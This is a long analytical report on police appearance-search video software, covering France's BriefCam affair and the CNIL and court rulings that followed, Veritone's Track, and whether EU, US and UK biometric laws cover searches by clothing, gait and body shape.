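None of these rulings depended on the retention period alone, but it determines how far back police can search. With a 24-hour limit in Oklahoma, the deputy would probably have received one or two sightings instead of more than fifty. Identification matters most when the authorities want to punish someone for a protest, as in Moscow. Footage that doesn't identify people gives them little protection, because the Baltimore police could identify the people shown as dots by other means.

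No American appeals court seems to have decided a case yet about searching ordinary street video by clothing or body shape. To find the laptop thief, the officer could probably search footage from cameras near the station for the half hour after the theft without a warrant, even after *Chatrie*. If the officer asked for every sighting of the red jacket in the city over the past month, a judge who followed Hill would probably require a warrant, but a judge who followed Lewis might not.

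## What happened when France tried to bring this software under the law?

France already had rules for this kind of software when its police began to buy it. A 2012 decree requires a force to declare such software to CNIL, the data protection authority, before using it, and requires a magistrate to authorise its use in each investigation. The police began buying BriefCam in 2015 and the gendarmerie in 2017, but for years neither force filed the declaration or obtained the authorisations. They began to comply after journalists revealed this in November 2023. Courts and regulators have since had to decide what towns may do with the same software.

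### Bought at a trade fair

After the terrorist attacks of 2015, the police had more video than they could watch in time to find the attackers. The gendarmerie had a similar problem in 2017, when 15 investigators spent a week watching recordings after an eight-year-old girl, Maëlys, disappeared from a wedding party.

Duthe and colleagues, who investigated the affair for the interior ministry, found that the police had no national plan for buying the software. Officers in Seine-et-Marne, near Paris, came across BriefCam at a security trade fair. The French distributor lent them a copy in 2015, and their department then bought the software. An officer in the Toulouse area discovered it in the same way and got permission from their immediate superiors to buy it. The police's internal inspectorate, which was later one of the three inspectorates that investigated the purchases, received two licences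 in 2021 without asking for them.

The police spent about €700,000 on 32 licences. The gendarmerie spent €587,000 on a first order of 37 units and later bought two more licences. By February 2024, 57 of the two forces' licences still worked. Most of the money came from one-off funds, including assets seized from criminals, so it bypassed the ordinary budget process, where someone might have raised legal questions.

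Investigators had little reason to ask either. Their superiors had approved the software, and they thought of it as a "super video recorder" or a "big magnifying glass". BriefCam also left no document of its own in the case file. An investigator used it to find the right moment in a recording, then copied that passage from the original footage into the file.

The ministry's lawyers, however, had several chances to settle the question. In February 2017 the national police sent them a draft decree on video analysis, which did not mention BriefCam by name, and got no answer. In 2019 the Paris police asked about BriefCam. The lawyers treated it as ordinary processing of personal data and did not apply the 2012 decree. They changed their minds in January 2023, according to CNIL's findings on the ministry in *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024). That was ten months before the press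 revelations, but the police did not declare BriefCam until a month after the revelations.

### The rules that nobody applied

The 2012 decree covers programs that help police to exploit and compare information gathered in criminal investigations. BriefCam is not an obvious fit, because it only selects passages of video and does not combine them with other data. On a narrow reading it would fall outside the decree. The ministry finally chose a broader reading, which brings in four main duties:

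- Before the first use, the force sends CNIL a declaration of compliance with a technical file. Since 2019 it also has to assess the risks to people's rights.
- A magistrate authorises the software in each investigation. Just after a crime, the law presumes this permission unless the prosecutor objects.
- The case file mentions both the use and the permission, and contains a report on the results.
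- The force erases any personal data that the software has revealed when the investigation closes, and within three years at the latest.

Duthe and colleagues found that no case file had mentioned BriefCam and that no investigator had asked a magistrate for permission to use it. In one case they describe, police were looking for the person behind a violent attack involving a scooter. The cameras were too far away to show a face, but they showed a two-coloured T-shirt with an unusual design. Over the following days, investigators obtained hundreds of hours of the town's recordings and ran an appearance search on them. Nearly ten days after the attack, the search found a man in an identical T-shirt, and further enquiries led to an arrest.

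The inspectors present this as a success and believe there would have been no arrest without the software. But if this case file, like the others, didn't mention the software, the defence could not have known that a program had picked the man out of hundreds of hours of footage of passers-by, or asked how many other people the search had returned. The inspectors thought this omission made court challenges to such cases unlikely.

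One older control applied throughout. An investigator who wants recordings from a town, a shop or a railway has to send the owner a formal request under a magistrate's supervision, so French police couldn't search a city's cameras whenever they liked, whereas American officers often can. But to avoid a wasted journey, investigators sometimes asked a town's camera operators to check informally whether the footage contained anything useful, and some operators had their own search software. The inspectors heard that these informal checks didn't happen in serious cases, but accepted that they could raise legal questions.

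It is also unclear how much protection the magistrate's permission gives. According to the inspectors, magistrates seem to authorise this type of software in general, without naming a program. A magistrate who signs such an authorisation may not know that the investigator is about to search video by appearance, and so may be unable to judge whether the case is serious enough to justify it.

### At least 563 uses and one face search

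On 14 November 2023, the investigative news organisation Disclose reported that the police had secretly used BriefCam since 2015 and were using its face recognition without judicial oversight. The interior minister ordered an internal inquiry, and CNIL opened its own. Both forces told their investigators to stop using the software.

The inspectors counted 177 uses by the police between 2015 and 2023, and 386 by the gendarmerie in 2022 and 2023. These are minimum figures based mostly on officers' memories. No service had kept a complete record, and BriefCam deletes entries from its audit log of user actions after 365 days.

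Even so, investigators did not use BriefCam daily. Seven of the 18 police services that had it reported using it once or never, while Toulouse accounted for 55 of the 177 uses. The gendarmerie's 39 units averaged about five uses a year. Most detectives had never heard of the software. Those who knew of it often had to take their video to another office, where staff had usually taught themselves to use it.

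BriefCam had added face recognition in an update and switched it on by default, without specifically telling its customers. By the time of the inquiry, 29 of the two forces' licences included it. Officers told the inspectors about one use, after the riots of summer 2023. Investigators loaded photographs of suspected rioters, some from the police's criminal records database, and the software found some of these people in street recordings. The footage showed them on the street but not taking part in the damage, so the police did not arrest them. The inspectors concluded that the search had no legal basis.

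There is some reason to doubt that this happened only once, because the inspectors relied on officers to report their own illegal searches and said they were certain of the officers' good faith. But frequent use is also unlikely, because armed robbers usually cover their faces, much of the footage came from the evening or night, and officers rarely used the software for anything. Disclose was right that the police had ignored the legal framework, but there is much less evidence for its claim that they were actively using face recognition.

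### What CNIL ordered

CNIL sent the ministry a questionnaire in December 2023 and received the answers in March 2024. In May its staff visited the Paris judicial police and the gendarmerie's central criminal intelligence unit. The gendarmerie unit had uninstalled BriefCam in March, so CNIL's staff couldn't examine it there.

In its decision of 15 November 2024, CNIL found that the national police had declared BriefCam about eight years after first using it. The gendarmerie unit, which had used it since 2018, sent its declaration only in October 2024, seven months after removing the software. The ministry had also failed to assess the risks in advance. CNIL rejected any exception for trials, since a trial on real recordings affects the people in them as much as regular use does. It added that magistrates had probably not given the permission the decree requires.

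CNIL found that the ministry had broken the law on face recognition in two ways. The search in summer 2023 was illegal, and so was the failure to prevent such searches in software that offered the function by default. The national police had sent its services a written reminder in February 2023 that they must not compare faces with any software of this type. The gendarmerie, whose intelligence unit told CNIL about the summer search, had not sent one. CNIL wanted a technical barrier as well as a written rule, and suggested several measures:

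- An administrator switches the function off, so that ordinary users can't start it.
- If anyone switches it back on, the software automatically alerts the authority responsible for the data.
- Ideally, the force uses a version that does not contain the function at all.

Switching the function off through an administrator's account offers limited protection. Duthe and colleagues noted that most police users of BriefCam were also its administrators, so people who weren't supposed to be able to start a face search could often have switched the function back on. The automatic alert addresses this only if it reaches someone outside the unit who is prepared to act on it. A version without the function is safer. BriefCam's owner, Canon, stopped selling the face function in France from 1 January 2024, but this didn't remove it from copies already installed, and CNIL found that it was still technically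 available in some of the ministry's services.

CNIL issued a reminder of the law for the past breaches. It gave the ministry two months to send the missing declarations and risk assessments and to block face recognition in all its investigative software. The order also covered Axiom and Physical Analyzer, two programs that the Paris police used to collect digital evidence. French law doesn't allow CNIL to fine the state, so much of the pressure came from publishing the decision.

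### A face search that accepts the back of a head

The gendarmerie unit told CNIL that, in practice, BriefCam's face recognition worked more like its older appearance search. It was less effective than the face recognition in the police's criminal records database, and it accepted a photograph of a person taken from behind.

This was partly a legal defence. If the function compared only people's general appearance, the search after the riots would not have involved biometric data, and the ban would not have applied. This did not persuade CNIL, because an internal document seemed to confirm that investigators had used face recognition to look for someone in a recording.

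A program can also accept a picture without being able to recognise anyone from it. According to BriefCam's white paper, which Duthe and colleagues quote, the face function measures features such as the distance between the eyes and the width of the nose. A photograph of the back of someone's head shows neither. The software gives each face one to three stars, and one star generally means that it couldn't extract enough information to compare the face with others. The photograph from behind may have received one star.

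The unit's remark still raises a problem for any rule that bans one function and allows the other. If the two give similar results, investigators can do much of the forbidden work with the permitted function. The inspectors distinguished the two on technical grounds, describing appearance search as an analysis of pixels that creates no mathematical template of a person. That description is doubtful for recent versions, because they normally compare embeddings, which are much like face templates.

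### Where the documents disagree

Duthe and colleagues date BriefCam's face recognition to November 2018, but the gendarmerie told CNIL that it arrived with an update in 2022. CNPP, a security consultancy, gives April 2018 in its *Rapport d’expertise technique*, an audit it carried out in December 2023 for Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of towns on the Normandy coast. Customers installed updates at different times, which may explain the gendarmerie's date but not why the other two differ.

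CNIL dates the first use of Système V, the state's own replacement for BriefCam, to 2021. The inspectors wrote in February 2024 that seven units were still testing it. CNIL and the inspectors may be describing the same trials, since CNIL counts a trial as use.

The document CNIL cites about the face search is dated 10 January 2023, but the riots began that June. It belongs to a set of annexes on BriefCam prepared for the inspectors, who were working in January 2024, so the year is probably a mistake. If the date is correct, there was an earlier face search that neither inquiry identified.

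A more important disagreement concerns the log. BriefCam told the inspectors that its log did not record which functions people used, so they did not check it for face searches. But when CNPP opened the log at Cœur Côte Fleurie, it found that the IT department's account had created a face watchlist at 16:20 on 28 February 2023 and deleted it eight seconds later. If the police versions recorded the same events, the inspectors could have checked the summer of 2023 themselves, because a 365-day log still covered it in early 2024. The forces had a mix of old and new versions, so this may not have worked everywhere.

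Even this log was not conclusive, because two database accounts had permission to change its entries and their passwords appeared in the server's own event records. CNPP concluded that the towns had not actively used face recognition in the last year, the only period the log covered. Its evidence fits that conclusion but can't show what happened earlier, and the towns had owned BriefCam since 2016.

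### Three towns before the urgent judges

Disclose's report also covered towns, which own most of the cameras on French streets. Duthe and colleagues, citing the report, write that more than a hundred municipalities and groups of municipalities had BriefCam. In a written question to the government, *Généralisation des systèmes de vidéosurveillance*, the member of parliament Guedj cites the same report and gives a figure of more than 200 municipal police forces.

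Within a week, the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'homme and several other associations and unions went to court. They used an urgent procedure in which a judge rules within 48 hours but can intervene only against a serious and manifestly unlawful breach of a fundamental freedom.

Cœur Côte Fleurie offered no defence and sent nobody to the hearing. It said in a press statement that it relied on BriefCam every day to advance investigations. In the order of 22 November, *Ligue des droits de l’homme et autres* (2023), the judge at the Tribunal administratif de Caen accepted the uncontested claim that the software could pick people out by height, skin colour, age, clothing or way of moving, and follow them automatically. No law or regulation covered this, and nobody had argued that less intrusive methods would fail. The judge found a serious and manifestly unlawful breach of privacy.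 According to CNPP, the court ordered the towns to delete the data they had collected with BriefCam.

The next day, the claimants lost in Nice. The city said that it had tried BriefCam at the 2016 European football championship and the 2019 carnival but no longer used it, and that it had never activated the licence for face recognition. It had tested face recognition at the 2019 carnival with another company's product. In Tribunal administratif de Nice's *Ligue des droits de l'homme et autres* (2023), the judge accepted the city's account, partly because of an email that a manager in its IT department had written the day before. The claimants had only the press report, and the judge held that merely owning software capable of face recognition did not prove a breach. They had to pay the city €3,000.

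In the third case, which concerned Roubaix in northern France, the claimants told the Tribunal administratif de Lille that several towns were concealing their use of BriefCam. Duthe and colleagues cite the resulting order of 29 November as confirmation that Roubaix had the software.

Cœur Côte Fleurie appealed, and on 21 December 2023 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the Caen order. The towns now had a defence, and CNPP had finished its audit a week earlier. The court found no serious and manifestly unlawful breach, because face recognition was off and the towns were searching recordings to answer requests from investigators.

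The outcomes in Caen and Nice depended heavily on what each side could prove. Outsiders can hardly show within two days how a town uses software on its own servers. Cœur Côte Fleurie lost when it said nothing and won after it explained itself. The December 2023 ruling therefore only weakly supports the view that such searches are lawful, since it established only that they weren't obviously illegal on the facts before the court.

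### Notices to six towns and a judgment in Moirans

CNIL inspected eight municipalities and published a summary of the results, *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État*, on 5 December 2024. It found no use of face recognition. Some towns used software to detect illegal parking, gatherings and other events automatically, which the law generally forbids. Others counted pedestrians and vehicles for statistics. That is legal if the town tells people about it, but some towns hadn't told them properly. CNIL gave six of the eight municipalities formal notice to comply with the law.

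Some towns also searched recordings by appearance or number plate when investigators asked them to. CNIL considered this legal if the town needed the software to answer the request and kept the system secure. Municipal police may not run such searches on their own initiative, because they have no power to conduct criminal investigations.

Seven weeks later, in January 2025, the administrative court in Grenoble took a stricter view and ordered Moirans, a small town nearby, to stop using BriefCam. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net had challenged the town's use of the software. The court found that the software processed personal data disproportionately and without a legal basis, even when the town was helping with a criminal investigation.

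The Grenoble and Cœur Côte Fleurie decisions are compatible, because the judges in Grenoble decided their case after a full trial, while the Conseil d'État had ruled in an urgent procedure with a much higher threshold. The conflict between Grenoble and CNIL is harder to resolve. CNIL's view is convenient for investigators, because the town already has the recordings and the software. But the 2012 decree and its safeguards were written for police services. If a town runs the search, those safeguards may not apply, even though its operators may be searching recordings of the same people for the same purpose.

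### Illegal parking outside Nice's schools

The city of Nice wanted software to monitor its camera feeds continuously during school hours and alert the municipal police whenever a vehicle stopped illegally outside a school entrance. CNIL advised in May 2025 that the law did not permit this, and the city asked the Conseil d'État to annul the opinion. It argued, among other things, that its software was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act.

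In *Municipality of Nice*, decided on 30 January 2026, the Conseil d'État ruled against the city. French law lists the purposes for which public authorities may film streets, including the safety of people in exposed places and the detection of traffic offences, but it does not mention algorithms. The court held that, without an express provision, permission to film does not include permission to analyse the footage systematically and automatically. The software's risk category under EU law did not affect the ruling.

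The city was using the software to look for parked cars in order to protect children, which is about as harmless a use as one could find. If it couldn't do that without a law authorizing it, it is hard to see how a town could catalogue everyone who walks past its cameras without one. The ruling dealt with live images, but its reasoning probably also covers a town that indexes all its recordings every night in case somebody asks for a search. A police unit that loads the recordings of one crime scene can instead rely on the rules for investigative software.

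CNIL's legal note *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024) argues that a law is needed because the constitution reserves the basic rules on civil liberties to parliament. So neither a city council nor a minister can set those rules alone.

### The Olympic trial

Parliament had passed such a law once, for the 2024 Olympic Games. The law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse live video at sports, leisure and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. A decree listed the situations the software could flag, such as abandoned objects, fires and crowd surges. The law banned the use of biometric data and face recognition, and no decision about a person could be based on an alert alone. Operators therefore couldn't use the trial to search for a specific person.

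The law set an end date of 31 March 2025 and required an evaluation. An independent committee, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a retired member of the Conseil d'État, found that results varied with the product, the place and the position of the cameras. The software was reasonably good at detecting people in forbidden areas but much less reliable at detecting abandoned objects and fires.

The government still wanted to continue, and parliament added an extension to a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. An extension until 31 December 2027 then appeared in the bill on the 2030 Winter Games and seems to have become law in 2026.

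The government could extend the trial despite a mediocre evaluation, but it had to go back to parliament to do so. Police use of BriefCam had no end date, so nobody in the police ever had to justify continuing it.

### What stopped a search before it began

Before November 2023, only a few limits could stop French police from running a BriefCam search. They needed a formal request to obtain recordings, and the national police had issued a written ban on face searches. Licences were scarce and machines were hard to get to, which probably prevented more searches than either rule did.

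The state had some influence over towns through its subsidies. In 2021 the interior ministry was encouraging them to try software that detects dangerous situations. After CNIL objected in July 2022, the ministry removed the software from its list of eligible equipment, and the body that manages the subsidies began asking applicants to certify that they did not use it, according to Duthe and colleagues. Towns must certify this before they receive the money, but the condition relies on them to tell the truth and doesn't affect towns that pay for their own cameras.

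The other measures followed the press report. The gendarmerie suspended BriefCam within days, and the police declared it to CNIL within a month. Because of the suspension, the gendarmerie's intelligence unit turned down three or four requests for help with large amounts of video. The inspectors warned that investigators would leave some recordings unwatched, and recommended that the police resume using BriefCam at once.

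The inspectors blamed part of the problem on slow procedures. Permission for a sensitive police system can take years, so they proposed letting forces begin a trial once they had declared it to CNIL. BriefCam is weak evidence for this change, although the change may be sensible for other products. Without face recognition, BriefCam needed no new decree, only a declaration and, in later years, a risk assessment. The police went eight years without sending the declaration, then sent it within a month once the press was paying attention.

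Système V is now meant to replace BriefCam. The ministry began developing it in 2020, and it has similar functions except for face recognition and number plate search. Each service runs it on a local server, and investigators can see only their own service's data, which they can't export. The forces declared it to CNIL in 2023, before the planned general rollout but, according to CNIL, two years after its first use.

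Système V will also be available to many more officers. BriefCam ran on 57 licences, mostly in specialist units. The ministry intends Système V for every service that investigates crime, including everyday offences, and planned to introduce it gradually from summer 2024. Detectives will be able to use it from their own desks, without the inconvenience that kept BriefCam's use rare, so limiting its use will depend much more on the magistrate's permission.

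The ministry was also considering face recognition for Système V. CNIL told the ministry to leave out every function based on biometric data. Before investigators could use such a function, the government would need to issue a decree, with a published opinion from CNIL and a review by the Conseil d'État.

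## Do laws on biometrics cover a search by clothing and body shape?

Most American laws on face recognition do not cover a search by clothing and body shape, because they define the technology by the face. EU law may cover it if the software compares people's gait or build, but not if it compares only their clothes. At least one company designed a product with this gap in mind.

### A product for places that restrict face recognition

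Track, a tool that the Californian company Veritone sells to police, finds people in recordings without analysing their faces. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025) describes a demonstration on footage from various settings, including the Capitol riot of January 2021 and subway stations. The user chooses a body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothes and accessories. Track finds people who match and can assemble a timeline of their appearances across several cameras. Police can add video from body cameras, drones, YouTube and residents' doorbells. In May 2025 Track worked only on recordings, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said a live version was less than a year away.

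MIT Technology Review reports that 400 customers use Track, including universities and state and local police departments. The figure seems to count only Track, since the article describes Veritone's wider set of tools separately. Those tools include face recognition, and their users include the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. The article doesn't break down the 400 customers or report how often they search. Federal prosecutors began using Track in criminal investigations in August 2024.

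Steelberg said the whole vision behind Track was "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist" in finding criminals. He added that Track also helps when a face is hidden or out of view. His account is good evidence of what the company intended, but it doesn't show that police bought Track to get around a ban. Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025) says some agencies turned to Track because at least a dozen states limit face recognition. However, it relies on the MIT article, which found it unclear whether anyone was using Track in a place with a ban.

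The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called Track the first non-biometric tracking system it had seen in use at scale in the United States. Avigilon had sold appearance search since 2017, so Track was probably just the first such system the ACLU had noticed. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, explained the group's main objection with the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. Their profile stays the same from day to day, so he said following them through many saved recordings is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". Wessler also expected police to search footage they used to ignore because it showed no clear faces. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, replied that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos, not a general surveillance tool.

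Veritone says that Track's models are not biometric. In Government Technology's *New Vehicle Tracking AI Aims to Address Privacy Concerns*, Gacek said that the software detects "human-like objects" and relies on traits such as the colour of someone's shoes. But according to StateScoop (2024), he also mentioned height and distinguishing marks, and a spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users can't search for it. BGR also lists the way a person walks, which the other accounts don't mention. People can't change their height or skin tone as they can their clothes, so whether Track uses biometric data depends on whose definition applies.

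### The laptop thief, seen from behind

Suppose the officer in the laptop case has only a clip of the thief walking away. The software turns the clip into an embedding that reflects his red jacket, gait and body shape, then compares it with the sightings from the sixty cameras. It doesn't use his face, and nobody knows his name.

Laws differ on whether they cover a search by clothing and body shape. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a companion directive for the police regulate the use of personal data. Some American states and cities have laws on face recognition or biometrics.

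| Law | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on live identification | "real-time" | Not covered, because the video is recorded |
| AI Act, rules for searching recordings | "for the purpose of establishing the identity" | Unclear, but probably covered if the software matches gait beyond the crime scene |
| GDPR and the police directive | "allow or confirm the unique identification" | Unclear as biometric data, but covered as personal data |
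| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | "scan of hand or face geometry" | Not covered |
| San Francisco's face recognition ban | "based on an individual's face" | Not covered |
| Maine's face recognition law | "physical characteristics of an individual's face" | Not covered |
| Oakland's biometric surveillance ban | Bodily or behavioural characteristics observed from a distance | Probably covered, except for the jacket |
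| UK Data Protection Act 2018 | "unique identification" | Unclear as biometric data, but covered as personal data |
| Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 | Characteristics that can establish identity alone or with other information | Covered, except for the jacket |

If the software compared only the jacket, none of these laws would treat the search as biometric.

### Three answers about body shape

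The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require the data to identify a person uniquely. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that legislators left this requirement out because the act also regulates software that sorts people into categories or infers their emotions.

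The broad definition is of limited help because the rules on searching recordings apply only to remote biometric identification. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, defines biometric identification as automatically recognising human features to establish a person's identity by comparing their biometric data with data stored in a database. The identification is remote if the person takes no active part, which is true of anyone who walks past a station camera.

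The answer is clear for clothing, because the European Commission says that a system that follows a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket doesn't use biometric data. It is almost as clear for gait, which the Commission counts as a behavioural characteristic. In one of its examples, police track a fugitive by comparing a stored profile of the fugitive's gait with video from transport hubs, and the Commission treats this as biometric identification.

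Body shape is harder to classify. Recital 15 of the act lists body shape and posture among the features that biometric identification can use, alongside the face and voice. But the European Commission says a police tool that tracks a fleeing suspect by "clothing colour and body outline" is not high-risk, provided that it doesn't extract or match biometric features. In a third example, witnesses describe a thin woman in her mid-thirties, 160 to 165 centimetres tall, with dark hair and brown eyes. The Commission classes a search based on this description as biometric categorisation, because the software looks for anyone who fits it. Categorisation is high-risk only if the software infers a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnic origin or health, so a search by height and hair colour isn't subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

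These examples are compatible if the test is whether the software has turned the body into a template specific enough to identify someone. That test is hard to apply to an embedding, because no single number in it represents the jacket or the shoulders. A developer may honestly say that the product searches by clothing, even though the network has learned to use people's build because that helped during training. A regulator could check by filming volunteers in two different outfits with their faces covered. If the software matches the same person across outfits much more often than chance, it is probably using their bodies.

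### Identity without a name

The European Commission says that identity includes more than someone's legal identity, and that police can make a targeted search for a person they can't name. A vendor could argue that the search in the laptop case doesn't establish anyone's identity, because the officer only wants to know where the thief went. But one of the Commission's examples is close to that case. A witness to a kidnapping gives police video of the suspect's face, and they look for the same face in recordings from other cameras along the escape route. The Commission counts this as a targeted search, and there seems to be no reason to treat a search by gait differently.

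The draft is inconsistent, however. According to one paragraph, linking criminal cases through biometric samples is not biometric identification. In a later example, police compare a burglar's face with biometric traces from other crime scenes to find out whether the same person was involved, and the draft calls this "initial identification". Both tasks link appearances of an unknown person, as re-identification does.

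The Commission accepts that a template made from a single picture of the suspect could count as a reference database. This largely rules out another argument a vendor might make, that the officer has no database of known people.

The vendor's best argument is probably that the search falls under an exception for analysing a crime scene. Police may use software to work out who moved where around the scene, even by comparing faces, as long as they use only material directly linked to the scene and don't match people against outside databases. The European Commission regards this as a step before identification, and so not high-risk. Video from the station at 18:10 clearly qualifies, but video from a shopping street half an hour later is linked to the scene only because the thief may have gone there. If that link is enough, the exception could cover the whole route.

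### Permission within 48 hours

The AI Act has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places since February 2025, with exceptions. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists these as targeted searching for victims, preventing imminent threats, and finding suspects in certain crimes. The act counts identification after a short delay as live, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting briefly. Searches of older recordings come under Article 26(10).

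According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use high-risk software to search recordings for a suspect must request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, within 48 hours of starting. A search for a missing person needs no authorisation. Police must limit each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, record it in the police file, and send regulators annual reports. They may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the software's output alone. Untargeted use is forbidden, and the Commission's example is running face recognition on everyone in a city centre over a weekend to look for offenders.

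Police also do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect. In one of the Commission's examples, an airport searches its cameras for a person whom police are looking for, using pictures from social media. Only the search that produces the first match counts as initial, so later searches for the same suspect need authorisation. On that reading, the laptop officer could find the thief at the bus stop without permission but would need it to follow him to the shopping street. Tracing the whole route takes only minutes, so the officer could finish and request authorisation the next day. If the judge refused, the police would have to delete the results but could keep the recordings, and the officer would still know where the thief had gone.

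These duties apply more clearly to the search than to the index, because a city that stores everyone's gait in case police need it later has not yet searched for anyone. Recital 95, which the European Commission quotes, calls for a closed set of lawfully acquired video and warns against indiscriminate surveillance, but a recital only helps to interpret the rules.

A vendor might also be able to use the act's exemption for some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, examples of which include indexing and searching. The vendor decides whether its product qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the product. Appearance search seems unlikely to qualify, because the Commission says a preparatory tool may provide only general input, not an evaluation of the case. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which can include evaluating their location or movements.

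### Not before December 2027

The duties in Article 26(10) do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Products already on the market have longer to comply. The rules apply to them from December 2027 only if their design changes significantly, and suppliers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems meant for public authorities into compliance. The European Union says this grace period covers every copy of a product model, including copies sold later. A police force could therefore buy a product in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and use it until August 2030 without the authorisation that Article 26(10) requires. A major update could end the grace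 period early, which gives a force some reason to keep old software.

The draft guidelines may also change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Regulators will start from the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but courts can reject it.

### How accurate is "unique"?

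Until then, European police have to follow data protection law. The directive that governs criminal investigations defines biometric data as the GDPR does, and allows police to process it to identify someone uniquely only where strictly necessary. The GDPR forbids a railway or a shop from doing this unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

Gait and body shape are clearly bodily or behavioural characteristics, so the question is whether the embedding allows "unique identification". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed a similar case in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. The Board considers that a shop storing biometric templates to detect that a customer has come back or entered another area aims to identify that person uniquely, even if the shop never learns a name. The laptop officer also wants to recognise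 someone in another area, which favours treating the search as biometric.

A vendor could use the software's error rate to argue that these laws don't apply. Even FarSight, which uses gait and body shape as well as the face, missed most of the people it should have found when researchers set it to avoid false matches. The vendor could say that a template this unreliable narrows the list of candidates but doesn't single anyone out. If a court agreed, less accurate software would face weaker rules, even though it brings more innocent people to an investigator's attention. A test based on the operator's purpose avoids this problem, because the officer is looking for a particular person however inaccurate the software is.

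Whether biometric laws cover these searches matters less in Europe than it would in the United States. In Europe, a sighting of a recognisable person is personal data even if it isn't biometric, so police still need a legal basis and must keep the search proportionate. The Grenoble court stopped Moirans from using BriefCam for these reasons, and CNIL restricted how towns used appearance search without having to call it biometric.

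### Laws written for the face

The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition. San Francisco's ban defines the technology as a process that helps to identify or verify someone "based on an individual's face". Maine's 2021 law also covers software that merely captures information about someone, but only from the face. Neither law covers the laptop search. San Francisco has a separate rule on surveillance technology in general, which would probably require the police to have a public policy for such a tool.

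Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law is the best known in the country. A company needs written consent before it collects someone's biometric identifiers, and people can sue for $1,000 if it breaks the law negligently or $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. But the act covers only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It doesn't list gait, and it expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. It also exempts state and local governments and contractors working for them, so it wouldn't bind the police even if the software did use faces.

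The act still influences what companies sell, because its strict rule and narrow definition encourage them to develop products that fall just outside that definition. A shop in Chicago risks a claim from every customer if it searches its recordings by face, but it faces almost no risk under the act if it searches by clothing and build.

Other American laws go further. California's consumer privacy law names gait patterns, but it regulates businesses rather than police. In 2021 Oakland extended its face recognition ban to other bodily and behavioural characteristics observed from a distance, in recorded or live video. Under that ban, an Oakland officer probably couldn't run the laptop search by gait or build, but could still search for the jacket.

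Wessler told MIT Technology Review that American laws often refer to "biometric data" without defining it clearly. The term usually means characteristics that don't change, so it is unclear whether it covers body size. People gain and lose weight, but rarely enough in a week to prevent software from matching them across cameras. Where no statute applies, the Fourth Amendment is the main remaining legal limit.

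### Britain's separate category for clothes

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 kept the European test of unique identification, so it leaves the same doubt about gait and build. One ruling suggests that British judges would apply the test broadly. In 2019, in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police over live face recognition, the High Court held that the police processed the biometric data of everyone whose face the cameras scanned, including people who weren't on the watchlist. The Court of Appeal later found the police's use unlawful for other reasons. By the High Court's reasoning, a gait search would process the biometric data of every passer-by in the index, not only that of the person being sought.

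Scotland's 2020 act on its biometrics commissioner uses a wider definition, which covers information about bodily or behavioural characteristics that can establish someone's identity, either alone or together with other information. Gait and build meet that test even if they only reduce the number of possible people, because a ticket or a bank card can then identify the person. Despite its broad scope, the act has fairly mild consequences. It mainly subjects the police to a code of practice and a commissioner who reports on whether they follow it.

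In a consultation opened in December 2025, the Home Office classed searches for clothing as object recognition and asked whether the new rules for biometrics should cover them too. This is a better starting point than most American laws, because the Home Office at least recognises that police can trace someone by a jacket. The answer will decide whether the laptop search falls under one set of rules or is split between two.

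The consultation closed in February 2026. In January, the government had already announced in a white paper on police reform that it would increase the number of live face recognition vans from ten to fifty. No new act on the subject seems to have come into force by early December 2026, so police are expanding their use of face recognition under the old rules.

### Widen the definition, or regulate the tracking?

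One remedy is to extend biometric laws from the face to the rest of the body. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board called for a general ban on automated recognition of gait, voice and other biometric signals in public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*. The Board later softened its position but still considered remote biometric identification in public highly undesirable. A 2020 bill in the US Congress would have stopped federal agencies from using recognition by gait or any "other immutable characteristic", but it didn't pass.

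Legislators could do this with a few words, and the rules on authorisation and record-keeping already exist. It would also address the most lasting kind of tracking. A person's gait or build can link sightings months apart, such as a protest in March and a clinic visit in June, while a jacket usually links them only for a day. If vendors responded by removing bodily features from their software, operators would find it harder to keep long-term files on people.

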